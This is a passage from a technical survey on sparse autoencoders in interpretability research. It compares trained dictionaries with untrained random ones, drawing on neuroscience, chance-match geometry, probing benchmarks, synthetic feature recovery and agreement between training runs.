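A readout also has to give the same answer for slightly different versions of an input. Legenstein and Maass (2007), in *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, studied this with simulated circuits of 540 spiking neurons. They tried 90 combinations of connection range and strength, and drew 20 random circuits for each. The inputs were noisy copies of 80 spike patterns, made by shifting the spikes by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. They trained a linear readout on 2,000 examples to sort the copies into two arbitrary classes of patterns, and tested it on 500.

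Performance varied widely between the settings, even though every circuit had the same number of neurons. Legenstein and Maass first looked at how far apart the circuit's states were after two clearly different inputs. This distance did not identify the best settings, because under most settings the states stayed apart long after the inputs had become identical.

They proposed two measures instead, both of which can be computed as the rank of a matrix. To measure separation, the experimenter runs the circuit on m different inputs and uses the resulting states as the columns of the matrix. If the rank is m, a linear readout can assign any outputs to those inputs. To measure generalization, the experimenter does the same with inputs that differ only in the way noisy copies do. Here a low rank is better, since a high rank means that the readout can give different answers to copies of the same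 pattern.

A sparse dictionary with far more latents than tokens passes the first test almost automatically, whether or not it has been trained. The second test is much harder for random weights to pass, and most of the evidence for this comes from neuroscience.

### The fly's random dictionary

The smell circuit of the fruit fly closely resembles an untrained top-k dictionary. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes how 50 neurons carry the odour signal to 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell sums about six randomly chosen inputs, and a single inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells. In SAE terms, d is 50, m is 2,000, k is 100 and the expansion factor is 40.

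Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether a code like this preserves similarity. They took 10,000 items from each of three datasets, two of images and one of word vectors, and looked for the 200 nearest neighbours of an item by comparing only the codes. The conventional method, locality-sensitive hashing, describes each item with k random projections. The fly's method computes many more projections and keeps the k largest, but it takes the same amount of computation because each projection sums only a few inputs.

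With k = 4 on the SIFT image dataset, choosing the four largest of 80 projections gave a mean average precision of 32.4%, compared with 17.7% for four projections picked at random. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the fly's method scored 44.8% and the conventional method 16.0% when the expansion was widened to ten times the input dimension.

Neither method learned anything from the data, so width and selection alone nearly tripled the score. Part of the reason is that, at the same code length, four fixed projections supply only their four values, while the identity of the four winners among 7,840 units can carry up to 47 bits by itself. The list of active latents in an SAE also carries information, whatever directions the latents have.

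Dasgupta (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, proves that linear functions of a random top-k code can approximate any continuous function of the input if m is large enough. Sinha and Tosh, in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, show that a simple linear function of the code can estimate the density of the data around a point. Neither result implies that 73,728 latents are enough for inputs with 2,304 dimensions.

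Six inputs per cell are enough because there are about 15.9 million ways to choose six inputs out of 50, so 2,000 cells will rarely duplicate each other. When all the connections are excitatory, more inputs can even be harmful because they make the cells more correlated. If the inputs vary independently, the average correlation between two cells before the threshold is 0.12 with six inputs each and 0.5 with 25.

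Models of the cerebellum, which expands its input in a similar way, support the same conclusion. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* reports that an expansion speeds up learning when each cell has few connections but not when it has many, although activity is about equally sparse in both cases. Sparse activity alone therefore can't explain the faster learning. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that the best share of active cells depends on the task, but that a small number of inputs per cell works well on every task it considers.

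Latents with random encoder vectors can have weakly correlated inputs without sparse wiring, because the weights have both signs and the effects of shared inputs mostly cancel. But in layers with one dominant direction, such as the middle layers of Pythia-160M, most latents have strongly correlated inputs at any width.

### Random expansion amplifies noise

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analysed how random expansion affects noisy inputs. In their model the inputs form clusters, each made up of noisy versions of one central pattern, as when the same smell is encountered on different occasions. A random matrix projects each input onto a larger layer, and a threshold leaves only a small fraction of the units active. A linear readout then has to sort the clusters into two classes.

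The expansion pushes apart members of the same cluster as well as different clusters. In a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky measured noise on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for unrelated ones. One random expansion raised the noise from 0.2 in the input to about 0.6, and sparser layers amplified it more. When few units are active, the ones that a small disturbance switches on or off make up a larger share of the total.

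We can use the same geometry to estimate how much an untrained dictionary of 73,728 latents with an L0 of 160 would amplify noise. An input noise of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.8 between two activations. With Gaussian encoder vectors, those two activations would share only about 47 of their 160 active latents, which is an output noise of 0.7.

This is compatible with the fly's good results. The average number of shared latents falls steadily as the cosine falls, which preserves the order of similarities, and nearest-neighbour search depends only on that order. A readout does worse, because what it learns from one token generalizes only weakly to a fairly similar one.

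Sompolinsky reports that the readout's error keeps falling as the layer gets wider if there is no noise, but levels off above zero if the inputs are noisy. When he expanded 100 dimensions to 1,000, the effective dimension was also lower than the width suggests, because the first 100 principal directions still had more variance than they would in truly random sparse data.

Learned weights did much better in the same model. Babadi and Sompolinsky assigned each cluster a random sparse pattern R in the large layer, and set the weights with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together:

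W = Σ_μ R^μ (S^μ)ᵀ

where S^μ is the centre of cluster μ. When 1% of the units were active, this removed nearly all of the noise at moderate input levels. The error still levelled off with width, but at a far lower value. The contrast grew with depth: in a stack of random layers the noise rose toward 1 and the readout fell to chance, while with Hebbian weights in every layer it went to zero.

This is some of the clearest evidence that learning can add something width cannot, but the size of the gain may not carry over to SAEs. Mao and Ryali, in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, point out that the rule requires the centre of every cluster, which is arguably more detailed information than the class labels. An SAE has to find any such structure from unlabelled activations, which may not form round clusters.

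### Good readouts and meaningful units

The capacity limit applies unchanged to an SAE. Its latents are functions of one activation, so the "history" has length one, and the readout's total capacity is at most the number of latents that ever fire. A trained dictionary can have a larger total than an untrained one only if more of its latents are linearly independent. But training can move capacity toward functions that matter, such as whether a text is in French. The theory of memory doesn't apply, because an SAE keeps no state between tokens, so any information about earlier tokens must already be in the activation.

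Reservoir researchers have little reason to care what a single unit means, because the readout uses all the units at once, but interpretability researchers usually look at latents one by one. The capacity limit also applies to a single latent, with N = 1, so its capacities over any set of orthogonal targets add up to at most 1, however wide the dictionary is. A latent with a capacity of 0.9 for French text has at most 0.1 left for everything uncorrelated with French. An interpretable latent is one with most of its capacity in a single recognizable function.

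The Hebbian model shows that a layer can support an excellent readout without any such units. Its weights are learned, but the patterns R are random, so each unit responds to an arbitrary set of clusters. Suppose there are 500 equally common clusters and a unit fires on five of them. After subtracting the averages, its capacity for detecting any one of those five is about 0.2. Someone who examined the inputs that activate this unit would find five unrelated smells, even though a readout over the whole layer could tell all 500 apart.

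## Finding a matching latent by choosing among many

A wider dictionary offers more candidates to anyone searching it for a French latent, and in principle, with enough latents, one will match any concept by chance. The number of latents needed depends enormously on the number of dimensions.

### The best of m random directions

Suppose a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in d dimensions, and the m encoder vectors of an untrained dictionary point in random directions. The geometry of a sphere then determines how closely we should expect the best of the m vectors to match the concept.

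1. The directions whose cosine with the concept is at least c form a cap on the sphere of all directions. The rim of the cap has a radius of √(1 − c²).
2. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the cap's share of it is roughly the radius to the power d − 1. One random direction therefore lands in the cap with a probability of about (1 − c²)^((d−1)/2).
3. Out of m random directions, about m · (1 − c²)^((d−1)/2) land in the cap. The best cosine is roughly the c at which this number equals 1.

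Solving for c gives

best cosine ≈ √(1 − m^(−2/(d−1)))

| Latents (m) | d = 2,304 | d = 200 | d = 50 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 73,728 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 34 million | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Step 2 overstates the probability, so these values are slightly too high. An exact calculation uses the distribution of the squared cosine, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives as Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2). For 73,728 latents, this gives a typical best cosine of about 0.09 in 2,304 dimensions and 0.55 in 50.

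Width matters far less than dimension. Halving d − 1 raises the best cosine exactly as much as squaring m, which would mean going from 73,728 latents to about 5.4 billion. When d is large, the squared cosine is close to 2 ln(m)/(d − 1), so it grows only logarithmically with width. To get a cosine of 0.9 by chance, a dictionary needs about 1,800 latents in 10 dimensions and about 5 × 10¹⁷ in 50. In 2,304 dimensions, the required number has more than 800 digits.

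A latent that is only weakly aligned with a strong concept can still detect it. Suppose French text shifts the activations by 20 standard deviations along the French direction. The input to a latent with a cosine of 0.10 to that direction then shifts by two standard deviations, which is enough to rank a random French token above a random non-French one about 92% of the time. The probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one is called the AUC, and chance is 0.5. So if a concept is prominent enough, a random latent can pass a detection test for it without being closely aligned with its direction.

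### Where low effective dimension helps

The right d for the formula is 2,304 only if Gemma's activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose instead that they vary equally along 50 directions and not at all along the others, and that the French direction lies in the space those 50 span. The best random encoder vector still has a cosine of 0.10 with French in the full space. But only the part of the vector inside the 50-dimensional space affects the latent's input, and that part is a random direction in 50 dimensions. The correlation between the best latent's input and French is then about 0.6, so they share about 37% of their variance instead of 1%.

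Real layers are much less even than this, largely because of massive activations. These are unusually large values that early layers write into a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If one direction holds a share w of the variance, the effective dimension is at most 1/w², so it is about 2 or less in all ten models.

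Putting d = 2 into the formula would predict an almost perfect chance match for every concept, which is absurd. A random latent in such a layer instead matches the dominant direction, which carries little meaning. In Pythia-1.4B, this direction tracks the length of the activation vector almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also trained classifiers on this direction alone for four text tasks, two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions. Their average accuracy was 38 to 40%, compared with about 35% for uniform guessing.

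The share of variance along the concept's own direction is a more useful number than the effective dimension. If no single direction dominates, a random latent's typical correlation with a concept is about the square root of that share. A concept whose direction holds 2% of the variance is as easy to match by chance as it would be in a space of 50 equal dimensions. A concept whose direction holds 0.01% is as hard to match as it would be in 10,000 equal dimensions, which is harder than in 2,304. Low effective dimension therefore makes chance matches much more likely for prominent concepts and less likely for the rest.

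The effective dimension also depends on which tokens are included. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, next to the layer that most SAE work uses, one direction holds 77% of the variance over all tokens. Its share falls to 15% without the special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, and to 9% if the experimenter never adds that marker. The corresponding upper limits on the effective dimension are 1.7, 45 and about 130. With 73,728 latents, the formula gives best matches of 0.63 at 45 dimensions and 0.40 at 130. These figures are rough because the variance isn't spread evenly over 45 or 130 directions, but they suggest that Gemma's most prominent concepts could have fairly good matches in an untrained dictionary.

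### Coincidences and accidental correlations

A latent can match a concept by chance in two ways, and testing the latent on new data eliminates only one of them.

The first is a coincidence in a finite sample. A latent that has nothing to do with French will still correlate a little with the labels on 100 examples. The best correlation among m unrelated latents follows the same formula as before, with n − 1 in place of d, because after subtracting the average, a latent's activity on n examples is a direction in n − 1 dimensions. For 73,728 latents, the best coincidental correlation is about 0.45 on 100 examples and 0.07 on 5,000. The formula fits less well for sparse latents that fire on only a handful of the examples. An unrelated latent's expected correlation on fresh examples is zero, so choosing the latent on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half avoids the problem.

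The second is a real but accidental correlation. If a random direction has a cosine of 0.10 with the direction for French, that cosine is fixed, so the random direction will detect French just as well on held-out text. A latent can also respond to something that happens to accompany the concept in a particular dataset. Held-out examples from the same dataset contain the same coincidence, so testing on them cannot reveal it.

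Trained latents also have this problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the single best latent for each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Gemma-2-9B. The best latent for recognizing headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had a test AUC of 0.78, although a language model described it as responding to strings of numbers. On another task, telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

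Even a latent with a sensible description can fail outside its dataset. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.999. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Descriptions can also be wrong, so an odd description doesn't prove that a latent's match was accidental. A latent described as responding to researchers' names identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, and it probably does respond to Italian things.

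An experimenter can catch accidental correlations by breaking them, for example by translating the text. They can also estimate how many to expect by running the same search on an untrained dictionary with the same number of latents.

### An SAE against an untrained dictionary of the same width

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, ran this search on descriptions of clinical trials. Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 latents and reads layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shen compared it with an untrained dictionary, which is a random matrix of the same size followed by a ReLU, and with the d = 4,096 coordinates of the activation, which the paper calls neurons. For each token, Shen counted only the 24 largest values in the SAE and in the untrained dictionary, and only the two largest among the neurons.

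| Measure | SAE | Untrained dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical attributes detected, of 167 (F1 above 0.5) | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes detected well (F1 above 0.7) | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Average F1 of the best unit | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Names verified, trial completion | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names verified, harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Accuracy in predicting completion | 64.8% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
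| Average error in predicting trial size, in participants | 363 | 379 | 383 |

The first test used 1,000 trials in which experts had marked 167 attributes of the eligibility criteria, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen chose the best unit on half of the trials and computed its F1 score on the other half. F1 is high only if the unit fires on most of the relevant trials and on few others. Because the scoring used new trials, the 19 attributes that the untrained dictionary detected reflect real correlations, not coincidences in a finite sample. The SAE detected three times as many, and seven times as many at the stricter threshold.

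The untrained dictionary also did much better than the neurons, but its larger number of latents probably explains little of the difference. In 4,096 dimensions, going from 4,096 random directions to 65,536 raises the best cosine only from 0.06 to 0.07. The neurons had other disadvantages. Massive activations occur in a few coordinates, which can easily fill both places available for each token, and in the prediction tests only 96 neurons appeared in between 1% and 50% of the training documents. An untrained dictionary with 4,096 latents would have separated the effect of width from these problems.

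In the second test, a classifier first selected the units that best predicted whether a trial would be completed. One language model then named each unit, and another used the name to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive ones. A name passed if the Matthews correlation between the second model's answers and the truth was at least 0.7, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. In the standard version, the active passages were those on which the unit fired most strongly. The harder version also included passages on which it fired weakly.

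The harder test is more informative for a random direction. The passages furthest along almost any direction may well resemble each other, so a name can fit them by chance. If the direction stands for the concept, the name should also fit passages where the unit fires weakly. Only 4% of the untrained dictionary's names fit those passages, compared with 25% of the SAE's. When Shen repeated the exercise with units that predict the number of participants, the gap was smaller, with 7% for the untrained dictionary and 16% for the SAE.

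The comparison of names has a serious flaw, though. The SAE's classifier could choose only from latents whose names had already passed a similar test, and only 1,772 of the 11,082 latents that Shen had named passed. This 16% pass rate isn't directly comparable with the untrained dictionary's 20% or 4%, because the earlier test used other passages. Shen did not screen the random directions or the neurons, so the screening must account for some of the SAE's lead, and possibly much of it. The test with expert annotations doesn't have this flaw, so it is the better evidence that dictionary training adds something.

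Prediction gave a different result. The SAE's accuracy on trial completion was 1.8 points higher than the untrained dictionary's, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +4.9. When predicting the number of participants, the SAE's 107 latents had a smaller average error than 107 random directions, but 408 random directions did as well as the SAE, with an error of 361. This is expected from random-feature theory, since a good readout doesn't need meaningful units.

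### Matching labels and responding to changed images

Shen tested only one dictionary width. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* trained SAEs with 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The images came from a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill colour, and from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object types. For each label, the experimenters looked for the latent with the highest F1, or a group of up to three latents in which each added latent covers cases the others miss.

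The matching score of an untrained SAE rose steadily with width for both image models and both collections. The experimenters therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score at each width. They chose and scored latents on the same labels, so the untrained score includes coincidences as well as accidental correlations, and the subtraction corrects for both.

Even after subtraction, some wider dictionaries matched better. On the scenes, SAEs trained on CLIP mostly scored higher as width increased, then levelled off. On the birds, BatchTopK peaked at 512 latents and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, peaked at 256, while TopK kept improving up to 2,048. All of these SAEs scored well below a classifier trained on the image model's raw output.

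To test whether the matched latents respond to their concepts, the experimenters used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object is removed from one of the two. A latent that stands for spotted breasts should switch on when the spots appear and off when they disappear. The untrained SAE had matched some labels but scored close to zero on this test, because changing the image breaks the accidental correlations that a random match depends on.

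Extra width often made the response to these changes worse. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP, the response on the birds peaked at a small width and then fell sharply, even as the matching score rose. On the scenes, three of the four types of SAE responded less well at the largest widths. This can happen because a latent for tennis matches the label "sports ball" well, but removing the ball may not switch it off. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, for example, the best match for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball.

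Matryoshka SAEs, however, kept improving up to 2,048 latents on the scenes, and the declines were milder with DINOv2. Overfitting may also contribute, because on the birds the two SAE types that peaked early also reconstructed test images less well as they grew wider. The results show that a better match to labels can accompany a worse response to the concept, but they don't establish that width itself is harmful.

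The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, fails to tell trained SAEs from untrained ones. FMS, which tests how well latents predict labelled attributes, also fails, but only on the birds. CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the image model's output stay close together in the SAE's code, scores the untrained SAE higher. Random expansions preserve this closeness well, as in the fruit fly's smell circuit.

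### Trained dictionaries of different widths

If chance matches were the main reason for good probing scores, probes on wider SAEs should do clearly better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on Gemma-2-9B using SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents. They chose up to a few hundred latents on training examples and tested the classifier on new ones. Averaged over their 113 tasks, AUC was nearly flat, falling very slightly as width increased. The number of latents active at once mattered more than width, and SAEs with more active latents gave better probes.

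This conflicts with the image experiments less than it seems to. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so going from 16,000 random directions to a million raises the highest cosine similarity expected by chance only from 0.07 to 0.09. The image experiments started with only 128 latents, where each doubling of the width makes a larger proportional difference, and they scored latents on the same labels used to choose them. Width also changes what a trained SAE learns. A wide dictionary may split one concept over several narrow latents, which would hurt a probe that uses only a few of them and could cancel the small gain from having more latents to choose from.

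Choosing latents can matter even when the curve is flat. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained classifiers on latents from trained SAEs of eight models, using the same four text tasks as before. Average accuracy was 74% to 81%, depending on the model, with 20 latents chosen for their connection to the labels, and 46% to 48% with 20 drawn at random from the same dictionaries. A single chosen latent, at 56% to 63%, beat 20 random ones in every model. Because the random latents also came from trained SAEs, this gap measures the effect of the search, not how well a search of an untrained dictionary would do.

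This matters for scores that report only the best latent, such as the probe loss of Gao and colleagues. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they fit a logistic classifier to every latent separately and keep the lowest loss. The classifier uses the latent's value before TopK sets most values to zero, so each latent acts as a single direction and the chance formula applies directly. For GPT-2 small, the score generally improves as the number of latents grows. Gao and colleagues compare it with the best coordinate of the activation, but that baseline is chosen from only 768 coordinates, while one of their SAEs for GPT-2 small has 131,072 latents to choose from.

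The SAE offers 171 times as many candidates as the coordinates do, so it would have some advantage even if it had learned nothing. In 768 dimensions, the best cosine similarity expected by chance is 0.13 among 768 directions and 0.17 among 131,072, so the advantage should be small for most concepts, though it could be larger for those in high-variance directions. An untrained dictionary with 131,072 latents would be a fairer comparison than the coordinates.

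Their SAEs for GPT-4 provide better evidence of learning, because their probe loss improves during training. The number of candidates stays the same throughout, and the SAE at step zero is an untrained dictionary. The improvement from step zero to the end, unlike the final score alone, therefore measures what training added to the best latent.

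## Reconstruction, recovery of true features and agreement between training runs

Searching a dictionary for a latent that represents French starts with a concept the searcher already has in mind. Many people also hope that an SAE will list the directions the network itself uses. The usual evidence for this is that the SAE rebuilds activations accurately from a few active latents. But an SAE can rebuild activations (reconstruction) without finding the directions that generated them (recovery). Two training runs can also produce SAEs that rebuild the same activations equally well with different directions, and so agree poorly.

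Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers measure recovery on artificial activations built from known features. On a real model, they can train an SAE twice and check whether the same latents appear in both runs.

### How well random directions rebuild noise

Suppose an activation of length 1 is pure noise, equally likely to point in any direction in 2,304 dimensions. We reconstruct it from the 160 directions that align with it best in a dictionary of 73,728 random directions. The following steps estimate how much of the activation this recovers.

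1. The cosine between the activation and a random direction is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or 1/48. It can be written as z/48, where z is a standard normal score.
2. The best 160 of 73,728 directions are the top 0.217%, which begins at z = 2.85. In that tail z² averages 9.97, compared with 1 over all directions.
3. The squared cosines of the chosen directions therefore add up to (160/2,304) × 9.97, or about 0.69. If the directions were perpendicular to each other, this would be the explained variance.
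4. They overlap, however. Multiply each direction by its cosine and add them up. The sum has a component of 0.69 along the activation, plus a sideways part whose squared length is also about 0.69. Rescaled to the best length, it explains 0.69²/(0.69² + 0.69) = 0.69/1.69, or about 0.41.
5. Refitting the 160 coefficients separately by least squares allows for the particular overlaps and raises the estimate to about 0.43.

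A subspace of 160 directions fixed in advance would capture 160/2,304 of the variance, or 0.07. Choosing the directions after seeing the activation captures six times as much. Nearly all the refitted coefficients are positive, so an SAE, whose latents are nonnegative, could in principle produce them.

The same calculation gives the effect of width alone, with 160 active directions throughout:

| Random directions to choose from | Estimated explained variance |
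|---|---|
| 160 (no choice) | 0.07 |
| 2,304 | 0.22 |
| 73,728 | 0.43 |
| 34 million | 0.62 |

The same estimate applies to real Gemma activations, because the dictionary's directions are random and their cosines with a real activation follow the same distribution as with noise. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an encoder for a frozen, uniformly random decoder of this width and sparsity on Gemma's layer 12, explained variance was 0.43 with BatchTopK and 0.46 with JumpReLU. A trained encoder can choose a better combination than the 160 best-aligned directions, but it can't refit the coefficients exactly for every activation. These two errors in the estimate partly cancel, which makes the match closer than it would otherwise be.

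A counting argument also puts a ceiling on how much of an activation a random dictionary can capture. There are about 10^494 ways to choose 160 directions from 73,728, and the chance that any one choice captures more than 74% of a given activation is about 10^−511, so almost certainly no choice exceeds 0.74. BatchTopK can loosen this ceiling somewhat by using more latents on activations far from the average. The fully trained SAE reaches 0.85, so its decoder must have adapted to the activations. But a decoder can adapt just by turning toward directions of high variance, which falls well short of finding features.

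### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, an expansion factor of 32. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. In one setting, every feature was active with probability 0.625%. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 6% down to 3 in a million, to roughly imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data.

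For each true feature, the experimenters found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity. When the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK had only 3 of 3,200 above a cosine of 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. These three methods still had an explained variance of about 0.67, which would normally be considered fairly good.

For 3,200 random directions, 100 dimensions and 20 active latents, the noise estimate gives an explained variance of 0.61 with a common rescaling and about 0.68 with refitted coefficients. This suggests that a dictionary unrelated to the true features could roughly match the score of 0.67, given ideal coefficients.

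With long-tailed frequencies, all four architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The loss provides little incentive to recover rarer features, since a feature that appears three times in a million samples barely affects the average error. The stated probabilities imply that the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%.

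It isn't clear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the limit doesn't match the data especially well, because the true number of active features varies from sample to sample by about 4 or 5 around its average of 20. BatchTopK failed even though it allows for that variation.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test in which features depend on each other. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature (a dog, say) can be active only when a more general one (an animal) is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

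Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder vector. The best architecture, Matryoshka, had an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the SAEs missed some information that was available to a linear readout. The shortfall could be due to the shortage of latents, which rewards an SAE for mixing several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as a problem that SAEs need to solve. The shortfall can't be due to a network that represents concepts in some other way, because the features in this benchmark are directions by construction.

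The clearest case of reconstruction without recovery in these experiments is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the highest explained variance of the five architectures but recovered the true features poorly. When the experimenters packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. A more flexible method of choosing directions can make better use of accidental overlaps, much as choosing 160 directions does with noise.

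Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on this benchmark and measured the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features. A random decoder would score about 0.15.

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Average best cosine, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Average best cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
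| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

All of these scores are well above the random level, so the SAEs learned something about the features. But Matryoshka comes last here and first in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different scores and training settings. Until someone works out which difference matters, neither ranking is a good guide to which SAE to trust on a real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds two reference points to the benchmark, SAEs with random weights and an oracle that holds the true directions.

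An SAE can reconstruct its data almost perfectly without recovering the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 features. Their reconstruction error was close to its minimum, but none recovered all the features, and only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches passed the cosine threshold of 0.95. The SAEs rebuilt the data by blending small amounts of many latents, using about 10 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features.

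### Why good reconstruction leaves the features undetermined

Sometimes the true features score no better on the training objective than other features do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for TopK when all activations lie along one direction, as they nearly do in some middle layers.

Two decoder vectors can lie 80° from v on opposite sides, so that each has a cosine of only 0.17 with v. If both latents are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and the sum points exactly along v, so they can reconstruct any positive multiple of v. Two more vectors, pointing the opposite way, reconstruct the negative multiples. There are infinitely many such solutions because the sideways direction can vary, and a second SAE can use one perpendicular to the first SAE's. Both SAEs then reconstruct every activation perfectly, but neither has a latent close to v, and no latent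 in one has an absolute cosine above 0.03 with any latent in the other.

The ambiguity can arise only when at least two latents are active. A penalty on total activity, which TopK lacks, would also remove the ambiguity here, because the leaning pair needs 5.8 times as much activity as a single latent along v.

Knowing the right dictionary may not be enough either, according to *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, for example, if a feature's two neighbours are both active at strength 1, the activation is the same as if that feature alone were active at strength 0.62. An SAE that selects the sparsest explanation will report the single feature, and the mistake will not show up in the reconstruction error.

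Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute disagreement between SAEs to training getting stuck in the loss's many local optima. Local optima can't be the whole explanation if the objective itself permits or even favours the wrong features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the objective can favour merged and split features even with unlimited data, in which case better optimization would reproduce the error more reliably.

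### Training the same SAE twice

To measure agreement, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both.

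SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Both figures are far above chance, so training on the same activations leads the SAEs to many of the same directions. The best match among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16, so random dictionaries would share no latents under this rule.

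Agreement between training runs fell with width and with the number of latents active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. The one-direction example would predict the effects of both the number of active latents and the penalty, but TopK SAEs recovered artificial features well without the penalty, so its absence isn't always harmful.

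Latents without a partner can still be meaningful. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with an accuracy of 0.87. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on something unrelated. A good description therefore doesn't show that a latent would reappear in another run, though Paulo and Belrose found that shared latents had better descriptions on average.

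Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found higher agreement among 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. They compared only decoder vectors and used narrower dictionaries, which probably partly explains the higher agreement.

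Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable latents fire. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often tracked phrases and broader meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupy similar subspaces. They conclude that training may divide the same region differently each time, and they reproduced this with artificial features confined to a few dimensions. The explanation is reasonable, but similar subspaces are weaker evidence than similar latents, because any dictionary fitted to the same activations will concentrate where those activations vary, whether or not it recovers the true features.

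### Agreement compared with random dictionaries

A common alternative to counting shared latents is to take each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary and average these values. This average is above zero even for two random dictionaries, so the right baseline is the average that random directions produce by chance.

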